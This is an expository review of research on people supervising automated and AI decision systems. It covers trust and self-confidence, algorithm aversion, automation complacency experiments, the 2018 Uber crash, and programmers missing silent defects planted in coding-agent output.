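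Li and colleagues could run another test on the data they already have. The order of the questions varied between participants, so the AI's confidence on the previous question was largely random. If Esmaily and colleagues' model applies, people should be more confident in an answer just after the AI displayed 95% confidence than just after it displayed 60%. If people learn from agreement, they should be more confident after a question on which the AI agreed with them. Practice or a difference in difficulty between the three sets of questions would not produce either pattern, so finding one would also strengthen the case that the AI caused the shift.

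Researchers could also give some of the observers a veto after they have watched for a while. If seeing the AI's confidence only changed how they rate their hunches, they should use the veto no more often than people who never saw it. If it made them feel surer of themselves, they should override more of the decisions they disagree with.

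## What happens to trust when a person can only watch?

If the observers in Li and colleagues' experiment could veto the AI's decisions, how often they did so would depend on both their trust in the AI and their confidence in themselves. Li and colleagues studied self-confidence but list no measure of trust, so we can't tell from their results whether people whose confidence moved towards the AI's also came to trust it more.

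Researchers usually infer trust from how often people follow the AI, but that measure would not have worked with observers anyway. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) uses two versions of it: how often a person's final answer matches the model's, and how often they switch to the model's answer after initially disagreeing. Observers give no final answer, so neither version can be calculated for them, and a study of observers needs other measures of trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that researchers measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ.

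### What researchers can still measure

A researcher can ask observers how much they trust the AI. Lu and Yin had people rate their trust from 1 to 7 and, in some experiments, guess how often the model was right. The guess is more informative because it can be compared with the model's actual accuracy. If Ana thinks an AI is right 95% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, she overestimates it by 15 percentage points. No such comparison can show that a trust rating of 6 is too high. Neither answer has consequences for Ana, though, so she can claim to trust an AI that she would never let decide her own loan application.

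Researchers can study an observer's behaviour, even though she cannot intervene, by measuring how often she checks the AI's work. They could hide the details of each case behind a button and count how often she opens them. But people also check less when they are tired or busy, and an observer has another reason not to check, since she can do nothing about any errors she finds. Rare checking could therefore mean that she trusts the AI or that she sees no point in looking.

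Researchers can also pause the task and ask the person whether she or the AI should do the next part. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, offered this choice in an income-prediction task that used the same census data as Li and colleagues' experiment. Half of their 72 participants had to decide whether to leave each question to the AI before seeing its answer. The researchers rightly call this a stricter test of trust, since someone who sees the AI's answer may accept it only because it matches her own. Participants left more questions to the AI when they knew its confidence was high, even though they could not see its predictions.

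An observer who chooses whether to keep a task or hand it to the AI briefly stops being an observer, but she bases the choice on an attitude she formed while watching. The choice is an imperfect measure of her trust in the AI because she is comparing the AI with herself. If she keeps the task, she may distrust the AI, or she may trust it but trust herself more.

### Trust and self-confidence in a pasteurisation plant

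Lee studied this comparison in four experiments for the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. They could use its three automatic controllers or do the work by hand. Lee introduced faults, some brief and some continuous, and tracked how participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

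In the first experiment, a fault affected trust over several trials, so people did not regain trust as soon as the plant worked again. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how much operators used the automatic controllers. Lee described this with a time series model, which predicts behaviour on one trial partly from earlier ones. In the third experiment, the model also worked with different faults.

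A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose that Ana runs one pump in the plant and rates her trust and self-confidence from 1 to 10. The percentage of time she leaves the pump on automatic is

use now = 0.5 × use on the last trial + 10 × (trust − self-confidence) + 25.

The first term represents habit, and the 25 represents a personal leaning towards automation. The pump has a fault on trial 1 only.

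| Trial | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Time on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 7 | 5 | +2 | 90% |
| 1 (fault) | 4 | 5 | −1 | 60% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 63% |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | +2 | 76% |

Ana uses the automation least on trial 2, when her trust has already begun to recover. By trial 4 she trusts the pump as much as before but still uses it less. Someone who inferred her trust from her behaviour would misjudge when her trust recovered.

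Lee's model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers. Part of this close fit comes from the operators' individual leanings, which the model includes and which corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. The figures do not measure how much trust and self-confidence would explain without those leanings.

If Ana becomes an observer, the last column of the table is 100% on every trial, because the pump always runs automatically. Her trust may still fall to 4 and climb back to 7, but nothing she does reveals it. A researcher with only a record of who controlled the pump would conclude that the fault changed nothing. The model's weights for trust and self-confidence also become impossible to estimate, because use of the automatic control never varies.

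The researcher needs Ana's ratings of both trust and self-confidence to predict what she would do with the controls. If both rise by a point while she watches, the difference between them stays the same and so does the prediction. If only her self-confidence rises, the model predicts that she will take over more often. Li and colleagues' results concern self-confidence in single judgements rather than in a manual skill, but here too we would need to know what happened to the observers' trust to say whether they would have become more inclined to overrule the AI.

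After a fault, trust could also recover faster in a person who can only watch than in one who can take over. An operator who switches to manual control no longer sees how the automatic controller performs, so she gets little evidence that it is working properly again. An observer who keeps watching sees every decision even if she distrusts the AI, though this helps only if she can tell which decisions are right.

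### People check less when they trust more

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments on operators of a simulated industrial process. The more operators trusted the automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

Monitoring is therefore a plausible sign of an observer's trust, but these are correlations, and either could influence the other. An operator who distrusts a pump may look at it more, and an operator who looks more may notice faults that make her distrust it. The relationship might also be weaker in observers because, unlike the operators, they cannot act on what they see.

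In Drzakowski's thesis, 253 students did a simulated airport security task, searching X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and could choose to use an automatic screener. Trust had positive effects on both using the screener and monitoring it, which does not fit the simple pattern. One possible reason is that a person who leaves the screener off has nothing to monitor, so trust can increase monitoring by increasing use. An observer's AI is always on, so trust could not increase monitoring in this way.

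Muir and Moray also found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. An error can therefore reduce an observer's trust in an AI even if it does her no harm.

Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system. An AI that classifies incomes probably looks like a single component to the person watching it. If it makes several errors about self-employed people, Muir and Moray's result suggests that the person may trust it less on everyone else too, whether or not it also classifies them badly.

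Psychologists disagree about what trust consists of as it develops. In Muir and Moray's account, it starts as faith, a belief that the machine will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen, followed by dependability and then predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with students and a simulated pasteuriser and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. This matters for people who can only watch, because they can still learn how dependable the machine is if they find out which of its decisions were right.

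### What happens when people see an algorithm's errors

In the first experiment of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people took the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Before making any forecasts, 90 of them only watched as a statistical model forecast the results of 15 students, and they saw each student's true result. A comparison group of 91 people skipped this stage.

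Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. They also reported less confidence in it, at 2.49 on a five-point scale versus 3.04 in the comparison group. Their confidence in their own forecasts was about the same as the comparison group's (2.60 and 2.70).

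In Lee's terms, the difference between trust and self-confidence fell from +0.34 to −0.11 because people learned about the model's errors but not their own. Participants gave these ratings after choosing between themselves and the model, so some may have marked the model down to justify their choice.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how often the forecasts would be right. The table also includes results from a later experiment in which 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers.

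| What people estimated | Had seen no forecasts | Had only watched the model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts within 5 percentiles of a student's result | 47% | 28% | 18% |
| Own forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 33% | 14% |
| States the model would rank exactly, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 |
| States they would rank exactly themselves | 16.7 | 9.1 | 2.2 |

The true values for the students come from the bonuses, which paid $1 for each of ten forecasts that was close enough. On average, the model would have earned $1.78 and the participants $1.38.

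People who watched the model had a more accurate view of it than people who had not. They lost trust in it, but they had started with far too much and still overestimated it afterwards. In the student task, they corrected much of their overestimate of the model but little of their overestimate of themselves, so they wrongly concluded that they were the better forecasters. Watching an AI can therefore make people worse at deciding whether to take over from it, even as their view of it becomes more accurate.

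In the airline task, participants estimated their own performance before making any forecasts. Those who had watched the model expected to rank only 9.1 states exactly, compared with 16.7 in the comparison group, probably because they had learned from the model's errors that the task was hard. Their general rating of confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed, at 2.83 compared with 2.92. Seeing an AI make mistakes can thus lower people's expectations of their own performance, but a broad question about confidence may not reveal this.

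Other participants made forecasts alongside the model and saw both sets of results, including their own errors. Across the five studies, 83% of them saw the model outperform the person, but they were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Most people who were equally confident in themselves and the model chose themselves. This resembles the personal leaning in Lee's model, but here it favours manual control.

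Li and colleagues' observers might not have reacted so strongly. In the student task, the model's forecasts were typically off by more than 20 percentile points, so almost all of them looked wrong. The income AI was right 80% of the time, so an observer with real-time feedback would usually have seen it succeed. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to accept algorithms whose predictions are nearly perfect, but 80% accuracy is well short of that.

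The study provides little evidence about how trust recovers, because participants watched only 10 or 15 forecasts and the model's performance did not improve during that time. Dietvorst and colleagues leave open how to win back people who have seen an algorithm err. Lee's first experiment is more informative because it showed that a brief fault continued to affect trust over several later trials. Muir and Moray found that trust otherwise changed very little with experience, so ordinary good performance may repair it only slowly. In both studies, though, operators could take over from the automation, which may have affected how quickly their trust recovered.

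### Judging the AI without feedback

Many observers never learn which decisions were right. If an AI rejects a loan application, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Benk and Sokol argue that people can calibrate their trust in an AI only if they have some way of judging whether its output is correct. Without one, people may judge the AI by whether it agrees with them.

Lu and Yin tested this with 301 people who predicted whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. The participants first worked on 20 questions that people in a pilot study had been confident about. Everyone answered the same questions with help from a model that was right on 70% of them, but the researchers varied how often the model agreed with the majority of people. It agreed with participants' initial answers 45%, 67% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Nobody received feedback.

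All three models then gave identical answers to ten harder questions. People who had experienced the most agreement were more likely to switch to the model's answer than those who had experienced the least (d = 0.49), and they followed it more even when it was wrong. They also considered the model more accurate, competent and reliable, and reported trusting it more.

Just as agreement can mislead people about their own accuracy, it can mislead them about the model's. Suppose that a participant believes she is right 90% of the time on questions she is confident about, and that her errors and the model's are independent. If the model is right with probability q, they agree with probability

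agreement = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

Agreement of 45%, 67% and 90% would then imply accuracy of about 44%, 71% and 100%. In fact, all three models were right 70% of the time. On 6 of the 20 questions, most people were wrong despite their confidence, and the model that agreed with them most made the same mistakes.

An observer also cannot use agreement alone to judge both the AI's accuracy and her own. If their errors are independent, she should expect to agree with the AI on 68% of cases when both are right 80% of the time, but also when one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. In the second case, the agreement rate does not show which of them is better. To learn about the AI, she has to assume something about her own accuracy, and vice versa. She will blame the AI for their disagreements if she starts out sure of herself, and blame herself if she starts out in awe of the AI.

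In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 participants after the first 20 questions that the model had answered either 50% or 80% of those questions correctly. From then on, this figure had a clear effect on how often people followed the model, but their earlier agreement with it no longer did. When the model's accuracy was 80%, people who had agreed with it more still rated it as more competent and reliable, but they didn't follow it any more often.

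That gap is a warning for anyone who studies observers. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that agreement still mattered after people learned the model's accuracy, even though it apparently no longer affected their behaviour.

Lu and Yin's third experiment suggests that people's reliance on a model depends on how sure they felt when they agreed or disagreed with it, as well as on how often they agreed. When people mostly agreed with the model on questions they felt sure about, they followed it less if they had also felt sure when they disagreed. When their agreements were on questions they felt unsure about, confident disagreements made no clear difference. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat a confident disagreement as an obvious mistake by the model. This evidence is weaker than that from the other experiments because the researchers excluded 94 of 402 participants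 based on how often they had agreed with the model, so random assignment could no longer guarantee that the remaining groups were comparable.

Unlike Li and colleagues' observers, Lu and Yin's participants made the final decision on each question, but both groups committed to their own answer first. If someone watches without first committing to an answer, the AI's answer may shape what she thinks she would have said, and she would then overestimate how much she and the AI agree.

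### When people blame themselves for the AI's errors

Self-confidence may matter more than trust when people decide whether to follow an AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of how people use AI in national security decisions, summarises research by Chong and colleagues (2022) on how trust and self-confidence change. In every group Chong and colleagues tested, self-confidence was the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's decisions. People with little self-confidence were more willing to rely on the AI, and confident people sometimes rejected good advice.

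Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves when the AI performed poorly. This can create a vicious circle, in which a bad AI lowers a person's self-confidence and she then relies on it more when she should rely on it less. In terms of Lee's model, the AI's error reduces her self-confidence when it should reduce her trust in the AI.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment, by contrast, people who watched the model err lost confidence in the model but not in themselves, probably because they had no part in its forecasts. Someone who accepts bad advice has also made a mistake and can reasonably ask why she accepted it, whereas an observer should find it easier to attribute the error to the AI. This explanation is a guess from two different kinds of study, but an experiment could test it by showing the same AI errors to observers and to people who had to approve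 each decision.

Which kind of confidence better predicts a person's choice may also depend on which one has changed. In another of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, everyone saw the results of both the model and their own forecasts, and the researchers varied how close a forecast had to be to earn a bonus. When the target was easy, people were more confident in themselves than when it was hard (3.20 compared with 2.67), but their confidence in the model was about the same (2.84 and 2.73). They also chose the model less often when the target was easy, and their higher self-confidence helped to explain the difference. In the experiments where only some people had seen the model err, those people chose it less often, and their lower confidence in the model explained part of the difference. They still avoided it more than their confidence ratings alone would predict. A researcher who wants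 to know what an observer would do with a veto should therefore ask about both kinds of confidence.

### Would a veto change how much people trust the AI?

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. Willingness to use a system is not the same as trust, so this finding does not show that observers, who can modify nothing, trust an AI less than supervisors with a veto do. A person who can correct an algorithm has less to lose from its mistakes, so she may be willing to use it without thinking any better of it.

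Definitions of trust differ on how much control should matter. Lee and See quote a widely used one by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". Someone who watches a system decide her loan application fits this definition well if she accepts the arrangement willingly. If she has no choice, her vulnerability doesn't show whether she trusts the system. A supervisor with a veto can let the same system run while trusting it much less, because she expects to catch its worst decisions.

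To separate trust from the comfort of being in control, researchers could show the same decisions to people with and without a veto, and ask both groups to guess how accurate the AI is. They could then let everyone choose whether to leave the next set of cases to the AI without a veto. If the veto had only made people feel safer, the two groups should give similar guesses and make similar choices. A veto could also lower trust by giving people a reason to look for errors, since those who look harder may find more.

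## How well do people notice the errors of a system they are watching?

A veto is useful only if the supervisor notices the decisions that call for one. Li and colleagues left interventions out of their experiment partly because they thought a supervisor who intervenes makes decisions in essentially the same way as a person with an AI advisor. This is reasonable once Ana suspects that the AI has made a mistake, because she then has to weigh her own view against the AI's, as she would with an advisor.

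The two positions differ in what happens before that point. An AI advisor gives Ana its answer on a case she has just studied, and nothing happens until she responds. As a supervisor, she has to pick a bad decision out of a long run of good ones, often without having studied the case, and before it is too late to change it. Her chance of correcting an error is therefore

P(notices something odd) × P(then judges that the AI is wrong) × P(then acts in time).

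Suppose Ana recognises 60% of the errors she looks into. With an AI advisor, she looks at every case and has time to respond, so she corrects about 60% of the AI's errors. If, as a supervisor, she notices a reason to look into only half of the errors and acts in time on 80% of those she recognises, she corrects 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%. Li and colleagues' argument covers only the 0.6, her judgement, which is the same in both roles.

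Li and colleagues partly answer this, because they expect people to intervene only when something reports an anomaly. If the reports are reliable, people don't have to notice errors themselves. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, from error detection, in which she has to identify the bad output herself and decide whether to override it. Li and colleagues' argument works best for handover on a self-contained case, such as a loan application that the supervisor can read from the beginning. It is weaker for a moving car, where she may have only seconds to understand what is happening, and it does not work for errors that nothing reports.

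### Why people miss errors

A supervisor may miss an error because she isn't looking, but she is complacent only if she checks the system less than its real error rate warrants. If faults are very rare, glancing at a gauge once a minute may be sensible, even though a person who does so will occasionally miss a fault. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, which is a sign of complacency only if the automation did not deserve that trust.

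A person supervising a system may also miss an error while watching for it. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This differs from complacency, because the person is still trying. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, gave participants a typical vigilance test before a NASA experiment, to check that the groups being compared were equally good at it. For half an hour, a pair of vertical lines appeared on a screen 30 times a minute. About once a minute the lines were 2 mm taller than usual, and the participant had to press the space bar. This is hard work even though very little happens. In a simulated 40-minute drive in a partly automated car, people detected fewer hazards as time went on, and they reported a high workload and stress.

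A supervisor can also lose track of what the system is doing. Researchers call her understanding of the current situation, and of what is likely to happen next, situation awareness. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers of automated cars who do other things have worse situation awareness than manual drivers. Adaptive cruise control manages only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, so the driver must still watch the road, whereas a highly automated car lets her do something else. Poor situation awareness makes errors harder to notice and slows her response to an alarm, because she first has to work out what is happening.

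### Faults that people stopped catching

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the classic complacency experiments, which had 40 participants in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main experiment, which had 24 adult participants.

The participants did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the system detected a fault, a red light came on and the system fixed it within four seconds. When the system missed one, the gauge's pointer drifted off centre but a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten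 seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key.

For some people, the automation's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

| Automation's reliability | Faults left to the person every ten minutes | How well people caught them |
|---|---|---|
| Constantly 87.5% | 2 | Poorly throughout |
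| Constantly 56.25% | 7 | Poorly, with no significant difference from the row above |
| Alternating | 2, then 7, and so on | Over 80% after the first 40 minutes |

The constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups did not differ significantly in fault detection during the first ten minutes, but they did in every ten-minute block after that. Both groups had caught faults equally well by hand before the automation started, so the people who later missed many faults knew how to spot them.

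The researchers had predicted this from psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who form an early impression of something stop re-examining it. Automation that always behaves the same way gives them no reason to revise that impression, even when it misses nearly half of the faults. This explanation fits the results better than the simplest alternative, that people stay alert if they have enough faults to deal with. People with constantly poor automation had seven faults to catch every ten minutes, compared with an average of 4.5 for the alternating group, and still caught a smaller share. The lack of a difference between constantly good and constantly poor automation is less certain, because each of those groups would have had only six people if the 24 participants were divided evenly.

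The missed faults are good evidence of complacency, and not only of busy people setting sensible priorities. The researchers had told everyone that the gauges would be automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel management, although they were still responsible for faults the automation missed. The alternating group received the same instructions and did no worse at those two tasks, so the others could apparently have caught many more faults without doing measurably worse at them.

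The effect nevertheless depended on people having other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants who only had to supervise the gauges detected faults very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Prinzel describes an earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone that fits this. People with a single air traffic control task supervised an aid that failed twice in two hours. They were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second. In a later experiment, moving the gauges to the middle of the screen did not prevent complacency, so the gauges' position alone does not explain why people missed faults.

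The observers in Li and colleagues' study had one case in front of them and nothing else to do, so they were not in the conditions that produce this kind of complacency. A developer who answers messages while her coding agent runs is much closer to those conditions.

When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had worked with constant reliability improved but still caught fewer faults than the alternating group. Their earlier lapses had been easy to overlook in the combined result. If the automation catches 87.5% of faults and the person catches 80% of the rest, together they catch 97.5%. If the person catches only 30% of the rest, together they still catch about 91%. The person's contribution has fallen by more than half, but this has little effect on the total until the automation fails altogether.

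These faults were also easy to see for anyone who looked at the right gauge. But when an AI wrongly rejects a loan application, the decision looks exactly like a correct rejection, and the supervisor can find the error only by examining the case.

### Confidence in one's own monitoring

Prinzel used a similar simulation to study how complacency relates to self-confidence, meaning here a person's belief that she is good at monitoring, not her confidence in a single judgement or in her manual skill. The 30 participants had up to 110 hours of flying experience, and most were training for a private pilot's licence. Prinzel split them at the median score on a questionnaire about their confidence in the vigilance task. The more and less confident halves had performed equally well on that task.

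They then supervised the gauges under constant or alternating reliability. Prinzel scored their monitoring with a measure of sensitivity,

A′ = [P(hit) + 1 − P(false alarm)] / 2,

where a hit is a fault the person catches and a false alarm is a response when there is no fault. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The confident half scored 0.89 and the less confident half 0.74. If false alarms were negligible, these scores would correspond to catching about 78% and 48% of the faults. The less confident people did markedly worse under constant reliability than under alternating reliability, and Prinzel concluded that only they became complacent.

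Confidence also had a drawback. When the workload was high, participants could hand the tracking job to the automation. 87% of the less confident participants did so, but none of the confident ones did, and the confident participants rated their workload higher. Prinzel calls self-confidence a "double-edged sword" for this reason, and adds, without reporting scores, that the less confident participants monitored better than the confident ones when the workload was high.

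These results call for caution. The difference in monitoring between the two groups of 15 gave F(1,28) = 247.82, which implies that their averages were nearly six standard deviations apart. The worst of the confident people would then have monitored better than the best of the others. A gap that large is hard to believe, because the two groups had just performed equally well on another monitoring task. In addition, Prinzel measured confidence but did not change it, so even if the association is real, making people more confident might not make them monitor better.

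Participants in Li and colleagues' experiment rated their confidence in their own income predictions, so the experiment does not show whether their confidence in monitoring the AI changed. If watching a confident AI made people surer that they could catch its mistakes, the direction of the association suggests that this might not make them complacent and might even help.

### Why better automation can make rescue harder

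The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to check its work. If the machine decides faster than the supervisor can, or considers more information than the supervisor can follow, the supervisor cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

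Automation also removes the practice that would help the operator. Running a plant by hand every day teaches her how it responds and keeps her picture of its state up to date. If she only supervises, she gradually loses the skill and starts each intervention without that picture. She has to take over in the situations that the designers could not automate, which are likely to be harder than the ones she used to handle. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely have to intervene, may require the most investment in training.

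Using AI as an advisor protects a person from some of this, because making the final decision keeps her involved in ordinary cases. But one of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" from generating everything with AI.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation has this trade-off. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which increases when a machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages. The stages run from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. More automation improved performance when the automation worked, but made it worse when the automation failed. The losses were most likely once automation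 moved beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

That threshold does not separate the advisor paradigm from the supervisor paradigm, because an advisor AI that tells Ana "not over $50,000" has already selected an answer, even if she makes the final decision. The findings give a reason to expect supervisors to cope worse with failures than people who receive only an analysis of the case, but they are weaker evidence about how supervisors compare with people who receive a recommendation.

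The trade-off doesn't mean that less automation is better overall. Suppose that people with a modest aid get 95% of cases right when it works and 80% when it fails, while a highly automated system achieves 99% and 40%. If the proportion of cases with a failure is f, the two are equally accurate when

95(1 − f) + 80f = 99(1 − f) + 40f,

which gives f ≈ 9%. When failures are rarer than that, the highly automated system makes fewer mistakes in total. The modest aid may still be preferable if mistakes during failures do much more harm than ordinary ones.

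Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in complex workplaces. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, they argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to use experiments on students with joysticks to estimate how many errors a control-room operator will miss. It is a weaker objection to the general mechanism, which requires only a reliable machine and a person who has something else to monitor.

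### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch it and take over if necessary. The operator had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so she could intervene as well as watch.

According to the NTSB's report on the crash (2019), the automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard to reduce the force of a collision it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator to do that. The operator had spent much of the trip looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

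At about 44 mph, the car covered about 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds, including 20 metres in the last second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had recently reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one.

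This case shows that a veto can be of little use when the person holding it isn't paying attention. By the time the operator had anything to judge, she could do almost nothing about it. Her failure was different from that of a person with an AI advisor, who might weigh their own opinion against the system's and wrongly defer to it. A single crash can't show how often supervisors fail in this way, and looking at a phone is a more obvious failure than the slow decline in vigilance. But a driver steering by hand could not have looked away for so long without the car leaving its lane, so steering would have constantly reminded her to look up.

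### Programmers who were sure that the code was right

Supervisors of AI agents usually have more time than that. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the code directly into the file. The participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and take as long as they wanted. They submitted the code once it had passed a set of automatic checks and they were satisfied with it.

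The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal. In one of these, the code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

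Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), excluding one task that had no usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most people contributed two tasks, so these 34 tasks may come from fewer than 34 people.

People were almost as confident when they failed to fix the defect as when they fixed it. In the first round of three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.12 when they failed and 4.30 when they succeeded. Across all six tasks, the success rate ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. A supervisor who checks more closely only when she feels unsure would therefore have had little reason to look again at most of the defective code.

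The participants had not simply waved the code through. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
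| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people only reran an example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" the code, without saying what to look for. Neither would necessarily reveal that refunds were missing. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant.

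Someone can be busy checking and still have no chance of finding the error, because they are testing the wrong thing. Activity is therefore a poor measure of supervision. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

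People had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked than of whether the code was right. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect. Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

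Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions did, but their confidence barely changed. They did not check more often, but their checks were better at revealing defects and they more often understood the results. Practice, as well as the feedback on their solutions, could have contributed to the improvement.

### After a visible failure

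A visible failure might make a supervisor less complacent, and several people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said it had. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious defect, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an error makes people more careful for a short time, and that one success is enough to undo the effect.

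The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the difference was only just significant when the researchers took this into account (p = 0.046). Tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The paper's overall figures imply that participants fixed 14 silent defects after a visible failure, but the counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. One of the paper's test results fits 13 of 24 better than 12 of 24, but this correction would make little difference to the conclusion.

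A bigger problem is that participants fixed 39% of silent defects before they had seen an obvious failure in that round. If a failure made them more careful and the effect then faded, they should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. An intervening success could conceivably make people less careful than before, but with 11 tasks, chance is at least as good an explanation. Over all tasks after an obvious failure, with or without a gap, they fixed 40%, practically the same as before one.

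These programmers could intervene in any way, and the code was not finished until they submitted it. They were therefore what Baum and Laux call gates, and had an easier job than a supervisor who has to stop an agent while it is running. They still left most of the silent defects in place. But the tasks had no consequences, and one participant said higher stakes would have led them to check more. Observers might have looked even less closely, since finding a defect would not have benefited them, but no observers took part.

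### When almost every decision is correct

Errors were common in all these experiments. A third of the programming tasks had a silent defect, and the gauge automation missed at least two faults every ten minutes. Organisations that let an AI decide usually do so because it is wrong much less often than that, and rarer errors make supervision harder even if the supervisor is fully attentive.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an AI's decisions is wrong. Its supervisor is good at her job. She flags 70% of the wrong decisions and only 5% of the correct ones. Of 100,000 decisions, 100 are wrong and 99,900 are correct, so she flags

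- 0.70 × 100 = 70 wrong decisions
- 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 correct decisions

Only 70 / (70 + 4,995) ≈ 1.4% of her flags are real errors. If she reviews 200 decisions a day, in a five-day week she sees about one error and about 50 correct decisions that look wrong to her.

The same supervisor would look far more competent watching Li and colleagues' AI, which was wrong 20% of the time. About 78% of her flags would be real errors, even though she would be no better at telling good decisions from bad ones. If the AI erred only once in 1,000 decisions and she still caught 70% of the errors, she would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,400 correct decisions for even half of her flags to be right.

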